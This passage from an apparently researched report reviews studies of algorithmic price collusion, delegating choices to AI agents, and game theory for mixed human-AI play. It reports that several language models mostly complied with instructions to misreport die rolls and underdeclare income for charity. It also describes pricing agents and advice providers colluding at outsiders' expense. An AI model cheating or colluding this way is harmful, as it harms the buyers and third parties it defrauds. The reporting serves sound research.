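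Q-learning algorithms have a similar weakness. About half of the near-optimal algorithms in Werner's three-seller markets had learned longer punishments, and most of those punishments used a price sequence found in no other simulation. A new rival would not understand these sequences, just as a new partner would not understand the private conventions of Hanabi agents trained by self-play.

### Petrol stations and online shops

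The experiments also help to interpret the study of German petrol stations from the beginning of the report. Where two stations competed, Assad and colleagues found higher margins only when both had adopted pricing software. When only one had, margins were similar to those under human pricing. Werner found the same pattern in his two-seller markets, possibly because a person competing against an algorithm is free to undercut it. But Assad and colleagues could not see how the stations' software set prices, so they could not check whether it punished undercutting.

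Evidence from online shops is also mixed. Werner cites a study of the Dutch marketplace bol.com in which the outcome varied with the number of algorithms in a market. Normann and Sternberg cite Musolff's work on Amazon, which found that simple pricing rules can help sellers collude tacitly by reducing the number of strategies a seller might follow.

Self-learning algorithms seem to be less common in online shops than simpler tools. Werner cites a survey of companies that sell pricing software to online sellers, in which 27 per cent claimed that their products were self-learning and 44 per cent used simpler methods such as fixed rules. For a small online seller, the tit-for-tat and dashboard experiments may therefore be more relevant than those with Q-learning.

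Real markets differ from all of these experiments in ways that could make collusion easier or harder. In the experiments, the products were identical, the buyers were simulated, and no new competitor could enter when prices were high. The human sellers could also change their prices as often as the algorithms could. At a petrol station, software may respond within minutes to a rival who reviews her prices once a day. She would gain very little from undercutting before the software matched her price, so she should be less inclined to try.

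### What the law counts as collusion

Economists consider tacit collusion a form of collusion, but courts do not necessarily do so. Under competition law in the United States and the European Union, it matters how the sellers came to act together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", or coordination that falls short of an agreement. A firm that only observes its rivals' prices and responds to them breaks neither rule, even if everyone's prices stay high.

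Two algorithms that learned separately to charge 4 would therefore probably be legal, although buyers would pay four times the competitive price. Proving a violation from prices alone would also be hard, because in roughly a fifth of Werner's two-seller simulations, prices were high even though the algorithms did not effectively punish undercutting. An authority would have to examine how the software responds to a lower price to tell whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

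Sellers face a greater legal risk when they all rely on the same company for their prices, because that company can link them. Hotels in New Jersey that used the same software argued that its recommendations weren't binding. In 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission replied that even non-binding recommendations can facilitate collusion. The experiment by Hunold and Werner partly supports both sides. On average, recommendations had no effect or lowered prices, but the strict version of them seems to have helped some groups reach much higher prices.

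California has gone further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others to adopt its prices.

In *Eturas* (2016), the EU Court of Justice considered a booking system whose operator sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Telling competing sellers through a dashboard that they will all earn more if they all press the same button raises a similar question. The answer would depend on what each seller knew about the others, particularly whether they knew that their rivals had received the same message.

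## What changes when people let an AI agent play for them?

Delegation changes a game partly because the person has to commit in advance. A seller who hands her pricing to an algorithm for a whole game can't undercut her rival on impulse. She may also feel less responsible for the result, since the algorithm sets the prices. If she gives it a goal rather than a rule, she may not know what those prices will be.

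Delegation can help people cooperate because it commits them to a choice, which protects them from temptation and from their own anger when somebody lets them down. It can also make them more selfish, because they feel less responsible. Earlier studies of people delegating to other people had found both effects, according to Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In one experiment, participants who chose somebody to divide money for them tended to pick whoever gave the least away. In another, delegation helped groups that had to reach a common target.

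### Reaching a target together

Fernández Domingos and others tested delegation to machines in the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which six players start with 40 coins each. In each of ten rounds, a player pays 0, 2 or 4 coins into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 coins, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose it.

If everyone pays 2 coins a round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 4 on average. But a player whose group will reach the target without their coins does best by paying nothing and keeping all 40.

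In one version of the experiment, 90 people each chose one of five simple programs to play for them. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes the programs. Three always paid the same amount (0, 2 or 4 coins). A "compensator" paid only if the other five players had together paid 10 coins or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" program paid only if they had paid 10 or more. Participants saw letters instead of these names. In another version, 48 people set up their own program by choosing an opening payment, a threshold, and what to pay when the others were above, at or below it. Nobody could change a program during the game.

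| Who made the payments | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Programs that people chose | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that people set up | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

The percentages are based on few groups. Four of the 12 human groups failed, compared with three of the 23 groups that delegated, so the difference could easily be chance. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't assigned people at random to play for themselves or to delegate.

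The programs people set up suggest why delegation might help. About 41 per cent compensated for low payments by others, 31 per cent always paid 2, and only 8 per cent never paid. Someone who has to make up for other people's stinginess round after round may get fed up and stop, but a program keeps paying. Fernández Domingos and colleagues therefore see delegation as a commitment device. The machine itself may not matter much. They cite experiments by de Melo and others in which people acted more fairly both when they programmed a machine and when they wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation.

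A larger experiment by several of the same researchers complicates the result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in groups of four with a target of 80 coins. The chance of losing everything after missing the target was now 50 per cent, so a group that paid nothing could expect to keep as much on average as a group that split the cost fairly, at 20 coins each. Some people played for themselves and others programmed an agent. Some could pay only 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, while others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. Everyone then played a second game they had not expected, and those with agents could reprogram them.

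When players had three amounts to choose from, groups that delegated paid in more but weren't significantly more likely to reach the target. When players had five, groups that delegated paid in about as much as groups that played for themselves, but reached the target less often. With five choices, 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves reached the target in both games. Delegation also made payoffs within groups more unequal, whatever the number of choices.

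Terrucha and colleagues blame a lack of precision. With three choices, delegating groups collected 92 coins on average in the first game, 12 more than they needed. In the second they averaged almost exactly 80, but a group that ends with 76 may still lose everything. In the last round, a person can see how much is missing and contribute it, while a program does this only if its owner planned for it.

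### Asking for profit and getting a lie

In these games, people had to choose or write an explicit rule. Commercial AI systems often accept vaguer instructions, such as "get the best result". *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such vague instructions make it easier for people to cheat.

Their participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six earned six cents whatever the die showed. The rolls added up to 35, and someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60 cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. They instructed the program in one of three ways:

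| Who reported, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A program, with a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A program, trained on one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| A program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that the examples and the dial let people bring about a lie without spelling it out. But they hadn't expected the drop from 95 to 75 per cent, which meant that even people who had to write "if the die shows 1, report 6" cheated more than people who reported for themselves.

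The figure of 15 per cent partly reflects how the researchers counted. The dial had seven settings, and they classed everyone who didn't choose full accuracy as a cheat. Someone who set it at random would have had a 14 per cent chance of counting as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers instead compared how much the reports exceeded the actual rolls.

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, but about half of the human agents reported honestly, even though they gave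 up money by refusing.

The researchers repeated this with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85 per cent. Machines carried out roughly 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating.

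Warnings helped mostly when they were specific. In the die task, GPT-4 usually became honest after a general reminder about fairness, while the three newer models usually kept cheating. The only warning that worked on all four was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A company would have to foresee each kind of cheating to write such bans. All four models are now old, dating from 2023 or 2024.

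This is collusion in the sense that a person and a machine act together at the expense of an outsider, such as the Red Cross. It also resembles tacit collusion between sellers, because nobody has to propose the scheme. The person asks for profit, and the machine chooses which numbers to report. But the machine earns nothing, and no threat of punishment keeps the two cooperating, so "complicity" may be the better word. Köbis and colleagues list collusion among the social complications their tasks leave out.

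These results probably differ from those of the collective-risk experiments for two reasons. First, participants in the collective-risk experiments had to state what their program would pay, and in the die task the most explicit instructions also produced the most honest delegation. Second, paying into the fund could save a player's remaining coins, whereas honestly reporting a low roll only cost money. Delegation may well make people tougher when the other side's loss is their gain. Fernández Domingos and others cite negotiation experiments in which people programmed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when they bargain in person.

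### People who don't use the machine

Delegation may also affect people who make their own decisions. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) studies a mild case, in which other people might ask an AI for advice but not let it play for them. It compares two groups of about 80 participants in Bonn. Neither group was allowed to use AI. One group knew that their partners couldn't use it either, while the other read that some of their partners might have AI help.

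Participants first played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and each token a participant contributed paid 0.4 coins to every member of the group. They then played a weakest-link game, in which each divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. An hour on the private project earned one coin. The joint project paid every member 1.6 coins for each hour worked by the member who spent the least time on it.

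| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Hours on the joint project | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Closeness to the others (1 to 11) | 6.2 | 5.0 |

Contributions were 22 per cent lower and effort 18 per cent lower. The researchers had predicted the drop in contributions but expected effort to rise, because an AI adviser might point out that everyone does best if all four give 20 hours. Participants apparently didn't count on that. An extra hour costs one coin and returns 1.6 coins only if all three others match it, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of this is at least 62.5 per cent. Even if each of the others is 85 per cent likely to match it, the chance that all three do is only 61 per cent. A little doubt about each partner is therefore enough to discourage effort, and participants did expect less effort from partners who might use AI.

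Their doubts were reasonable for some advisers. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each for advice on the weakest-link game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero hours 81 times, and Gemini 3 Fast recommended all 20 hours 95 times. In the public goods game, ChatGPT recommended contributing nothing 95 times and Gemini 43 times.

The experiment can't separate distrust of AI from resentment at an unfair rule. Participants who read that others might use AI also knew that they could not use it. They might also have contributed less if their partners had been allowed a calculator instead of AI. The statistical evidence is also thin. Judging by the published averages, the drop in contributions would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided t-test, and the drop in effort would be right at it.

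Earlier results also give reason for caution. Dvorak and colleagues found no such drop when people were unsure whether ChatGPT was deciding. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave one of two players a chatbot to consult and told both players about it. This made no significant difference to cooperation among 484 people who played a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. Players without the chatbot saw those who had one as more competitive and less warm, and in the trust game this perception was associated with less cooperation. The trust game had only about 100 people in each condition, divided between two roles, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

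### Letting the agents pay

People might also use agents to look after the common good while they keep their own money. Christoph Adami's group at Michigan State University simulated this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024). Each player plays a public goods game with a few neighbours, some of them AI agents, and strategies spread through the population when they earn more. According to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, the group ran each version of the simulation 100 times for 10,000 generations.

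When a player has four neighbours, each contributor in the group pays one coin, and the game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among the five. The player gets back r/5 coins for the coin she contributes, so she profits from contributing only if r is above 5. Agents that always contribute make everyone richer, but they don't change her return on her own coin. In the simulations, requiring agents to contribute therefore did not make the human players more cooperative.

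When players could set the agents' behaviour, they evolved to make the agents contribute while contributing nothing themselves. This result depends on the assumption that the agents' contributions reduced only the agents' own payoffs. In the collective-risk experiments, a program's contributions came from its owner's coins, so an owner who wanted it to be generous had to give up her own coins.

Agents that copied the player did raise cooperation. If a share m of the four neighbours are copies, a player who contributes brings in another 4m coins on average, and her decision returns r(1 + 4m)/5. Contributing therefore pays only if r exceeds 5 with no copies, or 5/3 with two. With four copies, it pays whenever r exceeds 1, and the dilemma disappears. The model assumes that agents can see and copy a player's behaviour perfectly, which real agents may not manage.

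### When many players have the same adviser

Millions of people may take advice from a handful of language models, so two people who seem to decide separately may be following the same source. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if each advice provider tries to maximise the average payoff of its own clients. In their model, clients meet at random, always do what their provider tells them, and don't know who advises the other player.

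Providers can't change the possible outcomes if the game is played once and each provider advises people in only one role, such as only buyers or only sellers. Shaki and colleagues prove that the overall outcomes in this case are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game, so everyone still defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A provider that advises only sellers has no clients among the buyers, so it has no more reason than a single seller would to consider buyers' interests.

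This changes when a provider advises both sides. In one of their examples, two players who cooperate get −2 each and two who defect get −4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −5. Provider A advises 90 per cent of the people in each role, and provider B advises the rest. Most of A's clients meet each other, so A does best by telling all of them to cooperate:

0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.

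If A told them all to defect, they would get −4. B's clients mostly meet A's clients, and B tells them to defect:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

Shared advice therefore produces cooperation even when players meet only once, but the smaller provider's clients do better. In other games, the larger provider's clients do better. For example, when three players choose between two options and those in the majority divide a prize, the larger provider's clients are more often in the majority.

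The assumption that clients follow the advice matters a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma. A single client of A who defected against the advice or switched to B would get −0.4 instead of −2.3. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that real users may switch providers, and say their model describes where things might lead, not current systems. ChatGPT advised the Bonn researchers to contribute nothing, as one would expect from an adviser that considers each user alone.

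Repeated interaction makes many more outcomes possible. Providers that care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure if all the others worked against it. In a sustained outcome, no provider could gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. This holds even when each provider advises only one role, so rival advisers can cooperate in ways that would be impossible in a single encounter.

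Providers can't easily tell whom to punish, because they see how often people in each role made each move but not whose clients those people were. If slightly too many people in a role defect, any provider with clients in that role could be responsible. In Shaki and colleagues' solution, providers come under review one at a time. The provider under review sometimes deliberately deviates, at random times that the others can't predict. If a second provider is secretly deviating, the two will eventually deviate at the same time and cause a larger change than the provider under review could have caused alone. This clears the provider under review, and the review moves on to the next provider. If changes that the provider under review could have caused alone occur too often, the others treat it as the culprit and punish it for a time.

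The proof shows that such cooperation is possible but does not show that providers would reach it, and the scheme requires them to know each other's share of clients in every role. The outcomes it allows may also harm people outside the game. Shaki and colleagues mention online advertising, where one platform may bid on behalf of several advertisers who want the same space. If the platform kept all their bids low, the advertisers would gain at the expense of the website that sells the space.

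## Can game theory predict what a mix of people and AI agents will do?

A Nash equilibrium predicts play well only if each player correctly guesses what the others will do and picks the best response. People do neither reliably. They make mistakes, and they often care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. Language models also depart from equilibrium, but in different ways, so adjusting the prediction in a way that works for people may not work for a mixed group.

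In rock-paper-scissors, for example, equilibrium play means choosing each move at random with equal probability, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models from 2025. The people and models all played 300-round games against simple programs, not against each other. Some of the programs followed a fixed pattern nine times in ten.

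Of the predictions tested, the equilibrium was the least accurate for both people and models. Departing from it can be good play, because a player who follows it by choosing at random wins one round in three whatever the program does, while one who spots the program's pattern can win far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, though people's win rates later reached a similar level. The fourth model, the open GPT OSS 120B, did worse than people and won less often as the games went on.

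The researchers then searched automatically for short programs that predict a player's next move. The simplest good program for people keeps a count of how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models count which move the opponent plays after each of its previous moves. On its own, the first kind of count can't tell an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors from one who plays at random. The program that fitted people predicted the language models less well, and the reverse was also true. Wang and colleagues treat these programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. (All the authors worked for Google, which makes the Gemini models.)

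Other games show differences in more than one direction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), by independent researcher Po Han Teo, collects 15 comparisons, largely from abstracts. In the table, the prisoner's dilemma results come from that paper, and the results for the other two games come from a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

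| Game | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Single prisoner's dilemma | 37% cooperate | 65% cooperate (GPT-3.5) |
| Guessing two thirds of the average | About 37 | About 18 (frontier models) |
| Ten-round public goods game | Contributions start near half and fall | Contributions stay level or rise (Qwen 2.5) |

Models differ from people in more than one direction, although Teo calls the direction strikingly consistent and describes models as fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. More cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is further from equilibrium, whereas a lower guess in a guessing game is closer to it. The sizes of these differences are also hard to compare, because few of the abstracts report them and several of the models are very old.

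Models also differ from each other. The working draft describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which the cooperation rates of 25 models varied 48-fold. Those models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end, but the small Qwen models that Teo tested kept cooperating even when the instructions identified the last round.

### Better choices are likelier, not certain

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, allows for mistakes. In its most common form, a player chooses action a with probability

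P(a) = exp(β × v(a)) / sum of exp(β × v(b)) over all available actions b.

Here v(a) is the payoff the player can expect from action a, and β measures how strongly payoffs guide the choice. With β at 0, the player chooses at random. As β grows, the probability that the player chooses the best reply approaches 1. Suppose one action is worth 3 and another 2. The player picks the better one 73 per cent of the time with β at 1, and 95 per cent with β at 3. If the worse action is worth only 1, the player picks the better one 88 per cent of the time with β at 1, because mistakes become less likely as the payoff lost by making them grows.

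The expected payoffs depend on what the other player does, and the other player makes mistakes too. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities are an error-prone response to the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning of the report, if the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 1 + 4q. With β at 1, both players cooperate about 23 per cent of the time in equilibrium. Cooperation is then worth 0.68 and defection 1.91, and a gap of that size leads each player to cooperate about 23 per cent of the time.

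For the same payoffs, a β of about 0.4 would give the 37 per cent cooperation seen among people, but no value of β could give GPT-3.5's 65 per cent. Defection always pays more in this game, so the formula always keeps cooperation below half. A player who cooperates more often than that must want something other than the points, or not be choosing by payoffs at all. People could also have cooperated for these reasons, but a fitted β treats all cooperation as error, including cooperation out of kindness.

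### Adding a traffic light

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players randomise independently, whereas Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, allows their choices to be correlated. In the game of Chicken described earlier, two drivers get 70 each if both give way. If only one gives way, that driver gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get nothing.

A traffic light can show green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. A driver who sees red knows that the other will go, so stopping earns 20 and going earns nothing. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going earns 100 and stopping earns 70. Neither gains by disobeying, and each earns 60 on average. Without a light or a convention, the drivers could play the equilibrium in which each stops 40 per cent of the time. Each would then earn 40 on average, and they would block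 each other in 36 per cent of encounters.

A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities for combinations of moves. A source picks a combination using these probabilities and privately recommends to each player their move in it. No player can gain by departing from the recommendation if the others follow theirs. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the concept doesn't give a single prediction. It also assumes that every player always follows the recommendation.

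*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) relaxes the second requirement and removes the ambiguity. It lets players ignore a possible gain from disobeying a recommended move, as long as the average gain multiplied by how often that move is recommended stays within a set allowance. The allowance can differ for each recommended move. Suppose the traffic light sometimes shows red to both drivers. With no allowance, it can do so at most 25 per cent of the time, because above that limit a driver who sees red would gain on average by going. An allowance of 2 points raises the limit to 30 per cent. Of all the sets of probabilities that stay within the allowances, the theory picks the one that spreads play most evenly over the possible outcomes. With very large allowances, it therefore predicts that every outcome is equally likely, and with allowances of zero it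 picks one particular correlated equilibrium.

The researchers fitted this concept and ordinary quantal response equilibrium to 12 two-player games in which each player has two moves. The human data came from experiments that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008, and the AI data came from 201,600 single decisions by six models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The table shows the average error, where zero is a perfect fit.

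| Players | Correlated quantal response | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|
| People with people | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| AI with AI | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People with AI | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The new concept did worse in the last row, the most important one for a theory of encounters between people and AI. But that row is weak evidence about either concept, because no person played with an AI. Zhao and colleagues multiplied how often people chose each move by how often a model did. If people chose "left" 60 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, the data show both choosing "left" 54 per cent of the time. Data built this way can't contain any correlation between their moves, so there was nothing extra for the new concept to capture.

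The new concept's success in the other rows is also partly due to its flexibility. A game with two moves each has four outcomes, so three numbers describe the whole pattern of play. The new concept had four adjustable allowances for each game, while quantal response equilibrium had only β. But flexibility doesn't explain all of its success. With a single allowance for all players and moves, its error for people was 0.007, still lower than 0.009. It also fitted better in six of seven AI games with more moves and in all 56 comparisons with three AI players.

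All these figures measure how well a concept describes the data it was fitted to. The theory does not determine what the allowances should be in a new game or with a new partner. The much larger errors for AI play also suggest that neither concept captures how these models depart from equilibrium.

### Simulated people who dislike losses

The formula for quantal response gives gains and losses equal weight. Prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, doesn't. It says that people judge an outcome by its distance x from a reference point, such as what they are used to earning. With the usual estimates, the value of an outcome is

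x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for a loss.

By this formula, someone who could lose 10 on a coin toss would accept the bet only if they could win about 25. According to the theory, people also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

Loss aversion can change what a player does in a game. In the stag hunt from the beginning of the report, a hunter who maximises expected value gives up a certain 3 for a chance of 4 only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to join in. A hunter who treats the certain 3 as the reference point and weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains needs to be about 87 per cent sure (leaving out the theory's other adjustments).

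Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated games between people and AI agents. The AI agents learned by trial and error to maximise expected value. Some of the simulated people also learned by trial and error but judged their options by prospect theory. Others, called "aware", knew all the payoffs from the start. The researchers ran seven two-player games, with and without memory of the last two rounds, and tried several ways of setting the reference point.

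Neither kind of learner had a clear advantage. In the battle of the sexes, the simulated people never did better than an opponent of another type. In a single-round version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, they did better than the AI agents. In the single-round stag hunt, two AI agents settled on hare, the worse outcome, under every setting, while an AI agent and a simulated person usually settled on stag. One might expect the opposite from the example of the loss-averse hunter above.

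Some results depend more on how the players were programmed than on loss aversion. In Chicken, an "aware" player works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own moves, then picks the move with the best result. It therefore assumes that the opponent will give way, and always pushes on. As a result, learners gave way to aware players, and two aware players collided in every round. A player without loss aversion that followed the same procedure would collide just as often.

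Waldner and colleagues' study involved no people, and its AI agents were simple learning programs, not language models. Their model is useful for comparing preferences under controlled conditions, and the comparison suggests that loss aversion alone doesn't determine who wins. They say the model isn't meant to predict behaviour.

### One seller who sets prices by hand

The approaches so far are meant to predict how often a player will choose each move. Proving a limit that holds for a wide range of behaviour gives a less specific prediction, but it can be more reliable. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) prove such limits for prices in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*.

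The model is the repeated price game from the beginning of the report, with N sellers, no costs and one sale per round. Prices run from 0 to 1 in small steps. The seller with the lowest price earns that price, and tied sellers split it. The market price is the lowest price in each round, averaged over the game. The competitive price is almost 0.

At first, every seller uses an AI agent, and the agents' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents can hold the price at 1 by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts it. Then one owner switches off her agent and sets prices by hand. The model assumes she follows a no-regret strategy, while the other agents keep their strategies, including their threats.

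Suppose her rivals' lowest prices in three rounds are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.80, and she charges 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70. She earns 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10. If she had charged 0.79 in every round, she would have won the first and third and earned 1.58, more than with any other fixed price. Her regret is the difference, 0.48, or 0.16 a round. A strategy is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over a long game, whatever the rivals do.

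Regret is calculated with the rivals' prices held fixed. It leaves out how they would have reacted if the seller had charged 0.79 throughout, so threats don't deter a no-regret seller. If ten sellers all charge 1, each earns 0.1 a round, but any one of them would have earned nearly ten times as much by charging 0.99, so a no-regret seller will sooner or later undercut the others.

If the agents punish undercutting by charging 0 for ever, the market price falls to 0. Threatening to charge 0.1 for ever would also deter other agents from undercutting, because an undercutter could then earn at most just under 0.1 a round after the first, which is no better than before. When a no-regret seller ignores this milder threat, the price falls only to about 0.1.

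### Why she gets a share, and why that lowers the price

Cleverer threats could keep the price higher, but only up to a limit that depends on what she earns. Suppose she averages c a round. A fixed price p would have won every round in which all her rivals charged more than p. Because she has no regret, p times the share of such rounds can't exceed c. Her rivals therefore all charged more than p in at most c/p of the rounds. If c is 0.1, they all charged more than 0.5 in at most 20 per cent of rounds, and more than 0.8 in at most 12.5 per cent. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to 1 limits the average of her rivals' lowest price, and so the market price:

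market price ≤ c × (1 + ln(1/c)).

(The formula, like those below, holds for a long game with fine price steps.) It also guarantees her a share of the market, however many rivals she has. If the market price averages 0.5, she earns at least 0.19 a round, more than a third of what buyers spend.

Colluding agents can't let her earn that much in a large market. Before she switched, the N sellers had at most 1 a round to divide, so a seller with no more than an equal share earned at most 1/N. If setting prices by hand earned her more, her agent's strategy would not have been a best reply, and the agents would not have been in equilibrium. So c is at most 1/N, and the market price is at most

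(1 + ln N)/N,

which is about 0.33 for ten sellers. The threats that hold the agents together keep her earnings low, and her earnings can be low only if prices are low.

Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price stays that high. Only one rival punishes the undercutter. It draws its prices at random so that she earns almost the same on average at any price between 1/N and 1. A tiny adjustment makes a price just below 1 her best choice, so she charges that, and the punisher's random prices determine how low the market price goes.

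Sellers may have unequal shares. The paper states its theorem for any seller with at most the median profit, but in that case it proves the formula only up to a constant factor. In a market of ten, such a seller might have earned as much as 0.2 a round. With c at 0.2, the calculation above limits the price to 0.52. The paper's proof uses looser estimates and gives a limit of (2 ln N + 4)/N, or 0.86. For a median seller, the theorem still shows that prices fall as the market grows, but 0.33 isn't a guaranteed ceiling.

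There is no such limit for the seller with the highest profit. Suppose nine agents charge 1 and threaten only each other, while the tenth charges 0.99 and makes every sale. If the tenth agent's owner takes over pricing and uses a no-regret strategy, she will also charge about 0.99, and nothing changes. The researchers regard this equilibrium as pathological, but conclude that regulators may learn more from checking the less profitable sellers.

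With only two sellers, the limit is 0.85, so a market can largely escape the effect. Each colluding seller earns 0.5, so a threat only has to keep an undercutter's earnings below that. The punisher can do this with random prices between 0.5 and 1, which are high on average. In a market of ten, the threat has to keep an undercutter's earnings below 0.1, which takes much lower prices. In the two-seller laboratory markets described earlier, replacing one algorithm with a person lowered the price from nearly the maximum to about two thirds of the maximum, well below the 0.85 limit.

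### Several sellers, and agents that know who they are

When M sellers set prices by hand, the argument becomes simpler. Call the market price D. The sellers together earn D a round, so at least one of the M no-regret sellers earns no more than D/M. Putting D/M in place of c in the formula gives D ≤ (D/M) × (1 + ln(M/D)), which simplifies to

D ≤ M/e^(M−1).

This limit holds whatever strategies the AI agents follow and whichever sellers switched. The table compares it with the limit for a single seller who had no more than an equal share.

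| Number | Highest price if one of this many sellers plays no-regret | Highest price if this many sellers play no-regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

The result for a single seller assumes that the agents chose their strategies in advance and can't adapt to her. It also assumes that no owner would earn more by switching to a no-regret strategy, which is a weaker condition than full equilibrium. If the agents know which seller has switched, they can form a new equilibrium in which they all charge 1, punish each other for undercutting, and ignore her. She then charges just below 1 and makes every sale, and the market price stays close to 1 however many sellers there are.

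In this arrangement the agents earn nothing, which their owners would be unlikely to accept for long. But in markets of four or more, the agents can also keep prices well above 0 while earning a share themselves. One agent competes with her using random prices, and the others stay at 1. The proofs establish that such equilibria exist, but not that real agents would find them.

Knowing who has switched also helps the agents much less when several people have switched. The limit for M sellers holds for every possible strategy, so whatever the agents know, two no-regret sellers keep the price at or below 0.74 and five keep it at or below 0.09.

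### Do people play this way?

Collina and colleagues assume, citing earlier research on auctions, that people play no-regret strategies. They don't test this assumption, but it only requires a seller to earn about as much as the best fixed price would have. The seller needn't spot patterns or plan ahead. One standard no-regret strategy, multiplicative weights, resembles quantal response in that the probability of choosing a price grows exponentially with what that price would have earned so far. A person who tries several prices and drifts towards those that would have earned most behaves roughly like this.

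Small mistakes don't invalidate the result either. If a seller in a market of ten falls short of the best fixed price by 0.05 a round, the limit of 0.33 rises to about 0.43.

The greater difficulty is that people respond to threats. Suppose a seller and nine agents all charge 1, and she doesn't undercut them because she fears a price war. She earns 0.1 a round. Charging 0.99 would have earned her 0.99 against the same prices, so her regret stays at 0.89 a round. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to her, and the price can stay at 1. Loss aversion could make such caution more common among sellers who have come to regard their share of the high price as normal.

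Many people in the laboratory behaved like this cautious seller. Most of those who faced one of Werner's collusive algorithms kept to the high price, although undercutting would have earned them 50% more while the algorithm still charged that price. Groups of human sellers also charged more as they gained experience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that players learn to undercut. Those markets had few sellers and few possible prices, so people might behave differently in a market of ten sellers, where each has less to lose from a price war.

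Time matters too, because regret has to shrink only over a long game. A shopkeeper who reviews her prices once a day makes just 365 decisions a year, and demand and costs may change during that year. Researchers could test the assumption without a new experiment, because the laboratory markets recorded every seller's price in every round, which is enough to calculate each person's regret.

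## What would give people good reason to trust an AI agent?

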